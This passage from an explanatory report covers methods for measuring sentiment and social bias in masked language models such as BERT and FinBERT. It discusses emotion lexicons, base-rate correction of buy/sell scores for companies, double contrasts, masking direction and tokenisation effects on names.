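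They also computed an emotion profile for each group. Five questions with 200 completions each gave 1,000 words, or 300 to 350 after removing duplicates. They looked these up in the NRC emotion lexicon, which marks about 14,000 words as positive or negative and as linked to any of eight emotions, such as fear or trust. It lists "selfish", for instance, as negative and linked to anger and disgust. About 70 to 75% of the completions were in the lexicon, and they dropped the rest. The score for an emotion is

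s_emotion(group) = listed completions linked to the emotion / all listed completions

The ten scores form the profile. RoBERTa's profile for Greece scored high on fear and sadness because of words like "failing", "crumbling" and "stagnant". BART's words for husbands included "reliable" and "responsible", which the lexicon links to trust.

The profiles don't weight words by probability, so the 200th completion counts as much as the first. The questions also assume that the group has some striking trait, and people often ask "Why are they always so …?" as a complaint. A high negative score could therefore come largely from the question, so differences between groups are more informative than any single group's score.

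Choenni and colleagues compared models by checking whether groups with similar profiles in one model also had similar profiles in another. The highest correlation, 0.44, was between the smaller versions of RoBERTa and BART, which share their training text. But smaller and larger versions of the same model also share their training text and showed almost no correlation, so a profile can't be read as a summary of the training text.

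### What further training on news changed

Choenni and colleagues tested how quickly such associations change by further training five models on news from the *New Yorker*, the *Guardian*, Reuters, Fox News and Breitbart. Each model made one pass through 4,354 articles from one outlet, with the usual task of predicting hidden words.

Training on news articles changed the completions. For police, RoBERTa's new words included "cold", "unreliable" and "deadly" after training on the *New Yorker*, and "polite", "loyal" and "exceptional" after training on Fox News. After training on Reuters, BERT linked Russia with being good at hacking and no longer linked Romania with gymnastics. Some shifts were already visible after about 1,000 articles.

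They measured the overall change as the drop in correlation between the emotion profiles before and after. No change would give a correlation of 1. In BERT, Reuters caused the largest drop in eight of nine categories of groups, including drops of 0.69 for countries and 0.53 for professions. RoBERTa was the most stable model, perhaps because its training data already included a lot of news.

The large effect of Reuters suggests that training Araci's FinBERT on about ten times as many Reuters documents could have changed many of its associations, even though its accuracy barely rose. If so, BERT and FinBERT may complete sentences about a company differently for reasons unrelated to finance, since ordinary news can shift associations too.

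It is less clear how much of the change reflects an outlet's opinions. Any further training changes a model somewhat, and training on a second set of articles from the same outlet would show how much. Training on Reuters articles also reduced the number of listed stereotypes that BERT produced. Choenni and colleagues suggest that more nuanced reporting transmits fewer stereotypes, but BERT may just have become more likely to fill blanks with words common in news reports. They also warn against drawing firm conclusions about the outlets from a few striking examples.

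### Nationality in six languages

Köksal, Yalcin and colleagues (2023), in *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing*, trained their own sentiment classifier to avoid using a biased one. Ordinary sentiment data can teach a classifier attitudes to nationalities, for example through a restaurant review that begins "Worst mexican ever". The team therefore generated more than 3,500 training sentences per language from templates like "This experience is making me feel happy", without any nationalities. They kept the language model fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it to separate positive from negative. Any attitude to a nationality in the results should then come from the language model.

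The model doesn't fill a blank in this test. [MASK] stands in for the nationality and provides a baseline:

relative sentiment = positivity of "This Greek person is neutral" − positivity of "This [MASK] person is neutral"

A positive result means the sentence looks more favourable with the nationality than with the mask. In this example the Turkish model gave −0.17 for Greek and +0.16 for Turkish, while the Dutch model gave +0.40 for Greek and −0.40 for Turkish.

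They tested one model each for Arabic, Dutch, English, French, German and Turkish, with around 15 nationalities per language. Syrian, Israeli and Afghan scored low in most models, and American and Indian scored high. In the Turkish model, Armenian came last and Korean came first. They connect the Korean result with Turkey's part in the Korean War.

They attribute low scores for recent immigrants to prejudice, and high scores for large, established minorities (such as Turks in the German model) to the text those minorities write themselves. Each explanation is plausible, but together they can account for a minority's score at either end of the ranking.

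A comparison with BERT's training text is better evidence. Köksal and colleagues collected every sentence in that text that mentions one of 30 nationalities, masked the nationality, and used a separate classifier to measure the average tone for each one. Tone correlated with relative sentiment at 0.59, so it accounts for about a third of the variation. Syrian had the least positive sentences and a relative sentiment of −0.20. Brazilian and American had equally positive sentences, among the most positive of all, but Brazilian scored +0.40 and American only +0.08.

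They argue that this strongly suggests the training text causes the bias. A correlation can't establish that, but the news experiment supports it, because changing the text changed the associations. The scores were also fairly consistent, with correlations of 0.94 between two types of classifier and 0.83 between two sets of English templates.

The method would also apply to companies, using a sentence like "Nokia is an average company" and the same sentence with the name masked. A score of zero would need careful interpretation, because the mask stands for whatever the model predicts in that position, which may be a well-regarded company.

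### Words that mislead the scorer

General lexicons fit business language poorly. "Aggressive" is usually a criticism of a person, but an aggressive growth plan may appeal to investors, and calling a company's accounting aggressive is close to an accusation. "Volatile" can simply describe a share price. *Towards Dataset-scale and Feature-oriented Evaluation of Text Summarization* (2024) warns that VADER may overlook words specific to a field. VADER also reacts to words it should ignore, such as "error" and "block", which distorted its scores for neutral technical passages in *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a set of test passages for research on emotion.

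A tester can avoid much of this by asking people who know the field to rate the completions inside the template. A few hundred ratings would probably cover most of the words that come up.

Human ratings may still differ from the way a model uses a word. In *Identifying and Measuring Token-Level Sentiment Bias in Pre-trained Language Models with Prompts*, Garg, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) tested 400 words that a lexicon lists as neutral, mainly with RoBERTa. They checked whether the model predicted each word more often after good reviews or bad ones. They also added the word to a review 5, 10 or 15 times and checked whether the model still chose correctly between "great" and "terrible". By these tests, 39.25% of the words leaned positive or negative.

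Nobody writes reviews that repeat the same word ten times, so the second test may exaggerate the effect. Whether the effect matters depends on what the score is for. Human ratings suit estimates of how readers would perceive the completions, but a tester who wants to predict how software built on the model will treat a company also needs to know the direction of the model's bias.

Negation causes a simpler error. In the template "Nokia is not a [MASK] company", the completion "great" is a criticism, but a lexicon lookup counts it as praise. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) notes that VADER has rules for negation. These rules only work if VADER receives the "not" along with the word. Moving the word into a new sentence, as Hutchinson and colleagues did, would also lose the "not". With a negated template, it is safer to keep the whole sentence and replace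 only the name, so that the classifier scores "Torvelin is not a great company".

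## Choosing between two words and correcting for base rates

A forced-choice test fixes two opposite words in advance and compares their probabilities in the blank, so it needs no lexicon or classifier. *Buy Tesla, Sell Ford* (Chuang and Yang, 2022) uses this method to check whether BERT and FinBERT favour some American companies over others. The method is easy to run on thousands of names, but a model can give one of the two words a higher probability for reasons unrelated to the company.

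### Buy or sell, for 2,653 companies

Chuang and Yang's template was "We should [MASK] the {name} stock". They filled the slot with 2,653 companies from the Russell 3000, an index of the largest listed firms in the United States. Their FinBERT was the one by Yang, Uy and Huang. For each company they took the probabilities of "buy" and "sell" and calculated a buy score:

buy score = P(buy) / [P(buy) + P(sell)]

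A score of 0.8 means that "buy" is four times as probable as "sell". The score doesn't depend on their combined probability. Probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02 give the same score as 0.0008 and 0.0002, although in the second case the model would nearly always fill the blank with something else, such as "hold" or "watch". Chuang and Yang report only the scores, so readers can't tell which case applies.

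They consider 0.5 the ideal score for every company. Both models' average scores differed significantly from 0.5, and FinBERT's was above 0.9. Their two explanations are that human language leans towards positive words in general and that FinBERT's training text may reflect years of good market sentiment. They conclude that the models are positive towards the stock market overall.

They then compared industries. For each of 11 sectors, they ran a regression to estimate how much higher or lower the buy score is for companies in that sector. These are four of the results:

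| Sector | BERT | FinBERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Materials | +0.022 | +0.011 |
| Utilities | +0.006 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Financials | −0.009 | −0.008 |
| Real Estate | −0.019 | +0.001 |

The equation in the paper has no intercept, but the regressions must have included one, because otherwise each coefficient would be the sector's average buy score, which for FinBERT is around 0.9. The figure for Materials therefore means that BERT's buy score is about two percentage points higher for those companies than for all the others.

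Two details make the results harder to trust. BERT's coefficient for Health Care is 0.00 but is marked as significant at the highest level, while a much larger coefficient for Industrials is not significant, so at least one entry is probably a misprint. Chuang and Yang also describe Financials as the least preferred sector in both models, but BERT's coefficient for Real Estate is about twice as negative.

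### Why 0.5 is not neutral

The sector comparison is better supported than the claim about the market because it compares companies with each other. The claim about the market compares them with 0.5, which is a valid baseline only if the model would assign "buy" and "sell" equal probability in this sentence for a company it has learned nothing about.

This is doubtful because people probably write "we should buy" more often than "we should sell" whatever they think of the company, since anyone can buy a share but usually only its owners can sell it. "Buy" may also be the more common word in general. If FinBERT gave every company in the index a score of 0.9, the score would contain no information about any of them. The model would even meet Chuang and Yang's starting standard that a system's scores shouldn't depend on the names in a text.

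Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, tested the same assumption on social groups. They examined StereoSet, a popular bias test that pairs a stereotypical word with an anti-stereotypical one, such as "strong" and "weak" in a sentence about men. A model's score is how often it gives the stereotypical word the higher probability, and 50% counts as unbiased. They reran the same word pairs with a different group in the sentence, for example women instead of men, using RoBERTa for three English datasets and a Slovak model for their own dataset.

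The table shows the average log ratio, which is the log probability of the stereotypical word minus the log probability of the other word. A positive value means the stereotypical word is more probable.

| Dataset | Stereotyped group | Control group | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender (filtered for quality) | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Race | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.095 |
| Profession | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
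| Gender, Slovak | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.035 |

More than half of every score remained when the sentence was about a group the stereotype doesn't concern. In the Slovak data, almost all of the score remained, and the remaining difference isn't statistically significant. Across sentences, the scores for the two groups correlated at 0.88 to 0.97. A tester who looked only at the first column would have reported the Slovak model as the most biased.

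Pikuliak and colleagues also checked whether the stereotypical words were just more common in books. The log ratios correlated with relative word frequency at 0.28 to 0.41 in the English data, so frequency accounts for at most about a sixth of the variation. Looking up "buy" and "sell" in a frequency list would not be enough to correct for the base rate, which is the probability each word gets regardless of the name. The tester has to measure it in the template itself.

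Testing the claim that the models are positive about the stock market requires a comparison with something other than stocks. A tester could give FinBERT "We should [MASK] the house" or "We should [MASK] the old car". If "buy" also outscores "sell" by nine to one in those sentences, the result for companies mostly reflects the base rates of the two words.

The high average also makes the two models harder to compare. The buy score can't go above 1, so the same change in the odds moves it less when it is already high. Raising the log ratio by 0.1 takes a score of 0.5 to 0.525, but a score of 0.9 only to 0.909. FinBERT's sector coefficients could therefore be smaller than BERT's even if the names had the same effect on the odds in both models. Using log ratios in the regressions would avoid this.

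### Dividing by the base rate

The usual correction comes from Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. They studied gender in BERT, and they masked the person rather than the description. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Write a template with a slot for the target and one for the attribute, such as "[TARGET] is a [ATTRIBUTE]".
2. Insert the attribute, mask the target and record the target's probability. For "he" and "programmer", this is the probability of "he" in "[MASK] is a programmer". Call it p_target.
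3. Mask the attribute as well and record the target's probability again, this time in the first blank of "[MASK] is a [MASK]". Call it p_prior.
4. Calculate the association as log(p_target / p_prior).

A positive association means that the attribute makes the target more probable. The log-probability bias score is the association for one target minus the association for another, here "he" minus "she".

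Suppose BERT gives "he" a probability of 0.10 and "she" 0.04 when both slots are masked, and 0.30 and 0.06 when the sentence mentions a programmer (invented numbers). "He" is five times as probable as "she" in the programmer sentence, but it was already two and a half times as probable without the programmer. The associations are log(0.30/0.10) = 1.10 for "he" and log(0.06/0.04) = 0.41 for "she". The bias score is the difference, 0.69, which means that "programmer" doubles the ratio of "he" to "she". *The BIAS Detection Framework* (Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues, 2024) includes the score in a toolkit for European languages and uses the prior because the training text may contain many more references to men.

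With gender there is no answer key to show that the corrected number is better than the raw one. Multiple-choice questions have one. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, applied much the same correction to GPT-3, which predicts the next word instead of a masked one. They divided the probability of each answer by its probability after a short neutral phrase. One of their tests asks whether a film review is positive or negative, which is a forced choice between two labels. These are the percentages of correct answers:

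| Size of GPT-3 (parameters) | Raw probability | Corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.7 billion | 53.7 | 72.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 54.5 | 80.0 |
| 13 billion | 69.0 | 81.0 |
| 175 billion | 63.6 | 71.4 |

Random guessing would get about 50%, so the raw probabilities of the two smaller models were close to useless, although the models could tell good reviews from bad ones fairly well. However, on a set of easy science questions, the correction lowered the largest model's accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3%. Still, the film reviews are the closest of these tests to choosing between "buy" and "sell", and the correction produced a large gain on them at every model size.

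### The correction in numbers

Most company names don't fit into a single blank, so a tester will usually want to keep the name visible and mask the attribute, as Chuang and Yang did. The correction then uses the same sentence with a neutral phrase in place of the name:

corrected score(company) = log[P(buy | company) / P(sell | company)] − log[P(buy | neutral) / P(sell | neutral)]

The next table shows this calculation for two companies, with "We should [MASK] the company stock" as the neutral sentence. All the probabilities are invented.

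| Name in the sentence | P(buy) | P(sell) | Buy score | Log ratio | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company A | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 2.08 | 0 |
| Company B | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 1.79 | −0.29 |
| "the company" | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 2.08 | |

Compared with 0.5, the model's probabilities strongly favour both companies. After the correction, Company A is exactly neutral and Company B is below neutral. Company B's odds of "buy" against "sell" are 6 to 1, a quarter lower than the neutral phrase's 8 to 1.

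It helps to report the probability of each word as well as the corrected score, because a change in either word can produce the same score. For Company B, "sell" is as probable as in the neutral sentence, so the whole difference comes from "buy". If "buy" had stayed at 0.08 and "sell" had risen to 0.0133, the corrected score would also be −0.29. A lower probability for "buy" does not obviously reflect the same association as a higher probability for "sell".

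The correction depends on the phrase. Suppose "We should [MASK] the firm stock" gives 0.03 for "buy" and 0.01 for "sell". The corrected scores are then +0.98 for Company A and +0.69 for Company B, and both companies look well liked. The gap between them is still 0.29. When the tester subtracts one company's corrected score from the other's, the neutral term appears in both and cancels:

log[P(buy | A) / P(sell | A)] − log[P(buy | B) / P(sell | B)]

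The tester therefore needs a neutral phrase only when making a statement about one company on its own. When comparing two companies, the tester can leave it out and doesn't have to decide which phrase is neutral.

### Contrasting twice

The last formula is a double contrast, because it compares two words and two names. Bao (2024), in *The Fill-Mask Association Test (FMAT)*, builds a general method on it. Bao's basic unit is the log probability ratio, which compares the same word w in two contexts:

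LPR(w) = log P(w | context A) − log P(w | context B)

With company names as contexts, the first step could be to subtract the log-probability of "great" after one name from its log-probability after another. The second step compares this difference with the same difference for an opposite word, such as "terrible". Comparing the two words first and the two names second gives the same result.

The double contrast removes two kinds of distortion, one of which comes from the words' base rates. Bao measured attitudes with sentences like "I [MASK] rose", comparing the probabilities of "like" and "dislike" for 25 flowers and 25 insects. Because "like" tends to be more probable than "dislike" whatever follows, Bao warns against interpreting the result for a single flower and compares flowers with insects instead.

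The other distortion comes from the name. Since the probabilities sum to one, a name that makes one word very probable lowers the rest. Suppose that in "Nokia is a [MASK] company" the model assigns half of the probability to "Finnish", and every other word is half as probable as it would be with an invented name. The log probability ratio for "great" is then −0.69, which looks like a negative association with Nokia. But the ratio for "terrible" is also −0.69, so the double contrast is zero.

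Kurita and colleagues' results show why one contrast may not be enough, even with a correction for the base rate. They calculated the bias score for long lists of character traits in the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]". BERT associated 80.0% of the positive traits and 78.9% of the negative traits more strongly with "he" than with "she". A tester with only the positive list would have concluded that BERT associates men with better traits. With both lists, the more likely explanation is that almost any trait, good or bad, raises the probability of "he" more than that of "she" in this template.

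Comparing every pair of companies is impractical when the list is long. Bao calculated the log ratio of male to female words for each of 50 occupations, then standardised the values by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. This method would suit Chuang and Yang's data well. Zero would represent the average company in the index, and standardising would remove the general lean towards "buy".

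When there are too few items for a reliable standard deviation, Bao divides by a theoretical value of 1.414, the standard deviation of the difference between two independent quantities that each have a standard deviation of 1. The log-probabilities of "buy" after two company names are far from independent, because the sentences differ only in the name. Their differences will usually be smaller, so this method will tend to make effect sizes for companies look small.

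Bao still maintains software for the method. Its manual, *The Fill-Mask Association Test* (Bao, 2026), tells users that raw probabilities "should NOT be directly used or interpreted" and that a single contrast may not be enough.

A double contrast doesn't remove an effect that a name has on one of the two words in particular. Best Buy, the electronics chain, is an obvious case because its name contains one of the words in the test. Pikuliak and colleagues, who recommend a double contrast for StereoSet as well, found that some of their Slovak results flipped when they changed the sentence from the present tense to the past. The corrected and uncorrected scores also showed bias in the same direction in only 51 to 62% of sentences, so the correction can change which examples count as biased as well as the size of the bias.

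### Masking the name or masking the attribute

Kurita and colleagues masked the target and Chuang and Yang masked the attribute. Bao allows both and treats them as technically interchangeable. In ordinary statistics they would be. Imagine 1,000 sentences that recommend buying or selling shares, of which 100 are about Company A, 800 say "buy", and 90 do both. "Buy" appears in 90% of the sentences about Company A and in 80% of all sentences, a ratio of 1.125. Company A appears in 11.25% of the "buy" sentences and in 10% of all sentences, which is again 1.125. Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, state the general rule:

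log[P(attribute | name) / P(attribute)] = log[P(name | attribute) / P(name)]

This holds when all four probabilities come from one joint distribution, meaning a single table with a probability for every combination of name and attribute. A masked language model has no such table. It computes each probability in a separate run on a slightly different input, and its training doesn't require the results to be consistent with each other. *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) points out that masked models, "strictly speaking", define a joint distribution only over the tokens masked at the time.

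Young, Chen and You (2023) explain the problem in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* by counting probabilities. With a vocabulary of two words, A and B, there are four possible two-word sentences. Their probabilities sum to one, so three numbers determine the whole distribution. A masked model produces four, because it gives the probability of A in each position both when the other word is A and when it is B. The fourth number can therefore be inconsistent with the other three. The surplus becomes enormous with longer sentences and real vocabularies. Models that predict only the next word produce exactly as many numbers as the distribution needs, so their probabilities can't conflict in this way.

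Young and colleagues derive the requirement that, for two names and two attribute words, the double contrast must be the same in both directions. They tested RoBERTa on 7,431 sets of word pairs in web text, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". On average, the two directions differed by 0.84 in the smaller model and 0.79 in the larger one. The difference between Company A and Company B in the worked example was only 0.29, so a discrepancy of typical size could easily reverse it. The words tested were next to each other, though, and nobody seems to have run the same check on company names and attributes a few words apart.

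Wagner and colleagues compared the two directions for seven masked models on tens of thousands of neighbouring word pairs from Wikipedia and from news published after the models' training. All seven were inconsistent to a statistically significant degree, but with so many pairs even a tiny average error is significant. The median discrepancy was close to zero and the spread was wide, which suggests that the inconsistency would affect an average over many names and words much less than the score for a single company. The larger models were more consistent than the smaller ones.

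The directions can disagree, so the tester has to choose one. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) is a bias test made of sentence pairs that differ only in the group they mention, such as "John ran into his old football friend" and the same sentence about Shaniqua. If the test masked the names, "John" could score higher simply because it is more common in the training text. The test therefore keeps the names visible, masks each shared word in turn, adds up the log-probabilities for each sentence, and compares the totals.

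This avoids bias from how common the names are, but not every other bias. Pikuliak and colleagues reversed the stereotype in such pairs, for example by changing "weak" to "strong", and the scores before and after the change still correlated at 0.52 to 0.89. This may be partly because the total score includes words like "are" and "really", whose probabilities can also change with the group. When they scored only the word that carries the stereotype, the correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.14 in the English gender data but stayed at nearly 0.8 in the Slovak data.

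For companies, masking the attribute is usually the better choice. It works for names of any length and resembles what happens when software reads a text that mentions a company. Masking the name instead measures which companies come up when people talk about buying shares. Before any correction, a firm like Apple would score high simply because writers mention it so often. If the names are single tokens, a tester can run both tests, and a result that appears in only one of them deserves little confidence.

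### What a neutral phrase can stand for

A tester who wants to describe a single company still needs a substitute for its name. Ideally, the substitute would show what the model predicts for a company when nothing indicates which one it is, but none of the usual choices does exactly that.

*Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) repeats Cao and colleagues' control for factual templates, replacing the name with [MASK], "N/A" or nothing. The measured base rate depends on the substitute as well as the template.

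Kurita and colleagues use a second [MASK], which stands for anything that could fill the slot. Wagner and colleagues point out that the prediction for one of two neighbouring blanks should be an average over all the words that might appear in the other. In "We should [MASK] the [MASK] stock", the second blank could be "Microsoft", but it could also be "remaining" or "old", so the base rates of "buy" and "sell" would partly come from sentences about goods in a warehouse.

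Using "the company" as the neutral phrase keeps the sentence about a company, but the phrase has associations of its own. "Company stock" often means shares that employees hold in their own employer, and employees are frequently advised to sell some. If the model has learned this, the neutral phrase will have a low ratio of "buy" to "sell", and ordinary companies will look better by comparison than they should.

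Holtzman and colleagues ran into a related problem when they estimated the probability of an answer without any context. The estimates varied wildly because such fragments had rarely appeared on their own in the models' training text. They got usable values by keeping the end of the original prompt. For "The bar closed because", the neutral phrase was "because", which indicates that a cause follows but doesn't mention the bar. For companies, this suggests changing as little of the template as possible and choosing a replacement that still makes the sentence about shares.

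A base rate can also reflect what people choose to mention rather than what is true. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2023) gives the example of a model that prefers "French" to "English" as a person's native language when the sentence doesn't say who the person is. A likely reason is that English-language writers rarely mention that somebody speaks English. Similarly, the base rate of "buy" reflects what people bother to write about shares, which may differ from what they think of them. The paper also finds that automatically optimised prompts have stronger leans than handwritten ones, so a tester who optimises a template's wording should expect to need a larger correction.

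As with an open readout, the most useful baseline is probably an average over many names. If the names are real companies, each score depends on which companies are in the sample. For example, a bank could score above the average for banks but below the average for the Russell 3000. An average of real companies also cannot show whether a model's associations with companies in general are favourable, because it sets the average company's score to zero.

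## How the form and fame of a name affect the result

Names cause problems that ordinary words don't. A tokeniser keeps some names whole and splits others, a name can have a second meaning, and a model's training data may contain a great deal about one company and nothing about another. Any of these can change a score even if writers think equally well of both companies.

### Names missing from the vocabulary

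A blank holds one vocabulary entry, so a test that masks the name can score only names that are single entries in the model's vocabulary. Kurita and colleagues faced this limit when they adapted for BERT an older test that compares European American and African American first names. They dropped every name missing from BERT's vocabulary, which left only five African American names. They also ran the shortened lists on GloVe, the older word vectors the test was designed for. The original study had found a significant racial bias in GloVe, but the result was no longer significant with the shortened lists.

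In their own cloze test, they used "black" and "white" instead of names, as in "the black person is [ATTRIBUTE]", mainly to keep the sentences grammatical. The test found a significant bias for these group words, but the result may not carry over to names like Lakisha.

Some groups' names are missing more often than others'. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, ran 5,748 American first names through BERT's tokeniser and found that White and male names stay whole much more often than others. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, found the same in 12 newer tokenisers. At least one of them keeps 47.2% of the names associated with White Americans whole, but only 17.6% of those associated with Black Americans. Differences in the names' frequency and length explain only part of the gap.

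Tokenisers also differ in how they split names. "Nancy" is one token in BERT and two in RoBERTa, so a study that excludes names of more than one token tests a different set of names in each model. With companies, the names left probably belong to large firms that the press often writes about.

### Scoring a name in pieces

Petroni and colleagues accepted only single-token answers in their factual test, because longer answers force the tester to make extra choices, such as how to adjust for length. A tester who wants to include split names can give the template as many blanks as the name has tokens. If the name n has the tokens n_1 to n_L, and t is the template with L blanks, the simplest score is a product:

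P(n | t) ≈ p(n_1 | t) × p(n_2 | t) × … × p(n_L | t)

The product penalises long names. In this invented example, every piece of every name has a probability of 0.05:

| Name | Product | Average log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One token | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| Two tokens | 0.0025 | −3.00 |
| Three tokens | 0.000125 | −3.00 |

The three-token name scores 400 times lower than the one-token name, although its pieces fit the blanks equally well. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, therefore average the log-probabilities:

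score(n) = (1/L) Σ log p(n_i | t)

*GeoMLAMA* (2022) also averages, but it fills the blanks from left to right, so the model predicts the second piece of "chopsticks" with "chop" already in place. This can overcorrect. Suppose the first piece of a three-piece name has a probability of 0.0001, and the other two, which are easy to guess from it, have 0.9 each. The average log probability is −3.14, almost the same as the −3.00 for a one-token name with a probability of 0.05, even though the product of the three probabilities is about 600 times lower than 0.05.

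Splitting a name can also lower its probability directly. Tokenisers typically build a vocabulary by adding strings one at a time until it reaches a fixed size. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) compared the last strings added with those that just missed the cut-off, which should otherwise be similar. Being in the vocabulary made a string up to 17 times as probable in small models and about 2.7 times as probable in models with 850 million parameters. These models predict the next word, so the effect in BERT could be larger or smaller.

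Most of the effect of a name's length cancels if the tester compares the name with itself, for example by dividing its probability before "is a great company" by its probability before "is a terrible company", because the name has the same number of pieces in both sentences. Length distorts the results most when a tester ranks different names by their raw scores.

Kassner and colleagues also restrict the answers to a list of candidates, such as all the cities in the data. With a multilingual BERT, this raised accuracy on multi-token answers from 3% to 17%, averaged over 53 languages. But the result depends on the list. When Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) expanded one list from 303 candidates to 8,827 in *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, the larger BERT's accuracy fell from 44% to 27%. A statement like "Nokia ranks third for innovation" would likewise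 need to list the competitors included in the ranking.

### When the model can see the rest of the name

Scores for whole sentences can have the opposite problem and favour split names. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) masks each token in turn, leaves the others visible, and adds up the log-probabilities to get the sentence's pseudo-log-likelihood. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, give the example of "souvenir", which BERT splits into "so", "##uven" and "##ir" ("##" marks a piece that continues a word). Even if "souvenir" is a surprising word in its sentence, "so" is easy to guess when "##uven" and "##ir" are visible.

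They compared the original score with two alternatives that hide more of the word. The table shows which other pieces of the word are visible to the model when it predicts each piece.

| Score | Predicting "so" | Predicting "##uven" | Predicting "##ir" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | "##uven", "##ir" | "so", "##ir" | "so", "##uven" |
| Left to right within the word | None | "so" | "so", "##uven" |
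| Whole word hidden | None | None | None |

The left-to-right version adds up, over every word w and every piece w_i,

log p(w_i | the sentence with w_i and all later pieces of w masked)

Kauf and Ivanova expected longer sentences to score lower on average and common words to score higher. With the original score, longer sentences scored higher in their main test set, and rare words scored much too high. Hiding the whole word fixed both problems but penalised split words too heavily. The left-to-right version did best, though it improved the four models' results by only 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points on a benchmark of 67,000 sentence pairs that test grammar. The gain should be larger in a test with many unusual names.

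Company names need one more change, because this method hides only the later pieces of the same word. In "Goldman Sachs", the model would predict "Goldman" with "Sachs" visible, which makes the prediction too easy to be a useful test. The tester should treat the full company name as one word and hide every piece of it that comes after the one being predicted.

Both versions are still in use. *BEAR* (2024), a test of factual knowledge, hides other pieces of the same word, while *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for measuring bias, defines the score in its original form. *CardioLM* (2026) reports both for its medical models. Readers need to know which version a paper used, and the term "pseudo-log-likelihood" alone does not identify it.

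### Leaving the name in the sentence

Masking the attribute instead of the name avoids all of these scoring problems. The attribute word must still be in the model's vocabulary, but the tester can check this in advance for a list of adjectives.

This also removes the direct advantage of common names. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found a term in the output layer that shifts predictions towards words that are frequent in the training text. If the attribute is in the blank, this term shifts predictions towards "buy" or "sell" by the same amount for every company, so it cancels in a double contrast.

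*AmchiBias* (Barbosa, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tests stereotypes about communities in the Indian state of Goa with pairs of sentences that differ only in the community's name. It uses Kauf and Ivanova's left-to-right score because models often split names such as "Tarvotti" (seafarer) into several tokens. But its formula adds up the scores for every word in the sentence, including the name, so a model could prefer the sentence about Catholics to the one about Hindus partly because "Catholics" is easier to predict. Scoring only the shared words, as CrowS-Pairs does, would prevent this.

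Splitting can still affect the result when the name is left visible, since the model receives the name in pieces. An and Rudinger put 686 first names into multiple-choice questions about social situations and tested a BERT model fine-tuned on such questions. For each name, they recorded which words in wrong answers tended to make the model choose those answers. From these records alone, they could almost always tell whether BERT keeps a name whole or splits it, even among names of the same race and gender. Whole names are also more common, though, so splitting may not be the only cause.

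Nayeem and Rafiei controlled for this better. They matched 200 pairs of whole and split names on demographic group, length and frequency in Florida's voter records, then measured how strongly three generative models linked each name to adjectives. In the models' middle layers, whole names were on average linked more strongly to praise such as "excellent" for a fellowship applicant, and also to "worried" in a medical assessment. The gap was large in one model, small in another and inconsistent in the third. At the final output, the average gap for hiring reversed.

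A tester therefore can't correct for splitting by adding a fixed amount per token. It would be safer to compare names with the same number of tokens, and to choose invented control names that match the real ones in token count.

### Names with a second meaning

Some company names, such as Apple, Ford and Target, are also ordinary words. The model starts from the same vector for "Apple" in every sentence and has to infer the meaning from the other words, but a cloze template contains very few. Some versions of BERT also convert all text to lower case, so "We should [MASK] the Target stock" could refer to shares in the company or to the amount of inventory a warehouse aims to hold.

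Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested six chat models on 49 company names with a second meaning. They asked for facts that fit only one meaning, such as the founding year of Apple or the colour of an apple. The models chose the right meaning 80.0% of the time, and 90.5% when the question named the type, as in "company Apple".

Most errors came from taking a name in its more popular sense. All six models tended to treat names like Jaguar and Apple as animals or fruit, but names like Ford and Boeing as companies. When asked for the birth date of "a person Boeing", one model's answer was that Boeing was a corporation. BERT is much smaller than these models, so it may well do worse.

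This makes "Apple is a [MASK] company" a better template than "Apple is [MASK]", but adding the word "company" may not be enough to rule out the fruit. As with Best Buy, a double contrast doesn't help either. If a tester compares "fresh" with "rotten", some of the difference for Apple could come from the fruit. Running the same template with "Apple Inc." would give some idea of how much.

### Traces of famous people

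A name can also carry associations from someone else with the same name. Shwartz and colleagues studied this in 2020 with text generators including GPT-2. After the word "Donald", the largest GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8%. After "I want to introduce you to my best friend, Donald", which is unlikely to be about a president, the probability was still 34.1%.

In one test of how models continue a name followed by "is a", Hillary was among the ten names with the most negative continuations in all four sizes of GPT-2, and Donald and Bernie were each among them in three. A simple classifier could nearly always tell the texts about Bernie from texts about other men. These effects depended on the training text. GPT-2 was trained on web pages, which discuss politicians a lot. In the original GPT, which was trained on fiction, the three names with the most negative continuations were Noah,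 John and Keith.

There is some evidence for masked models too. Shwartz and colleagues fine-tuned the larger RoBERTa to answer questions about short passages, then swapped the two names in each passage. The answer changed in 9.8% of cases on average, but in 34.6% when one of the names was Hillary.

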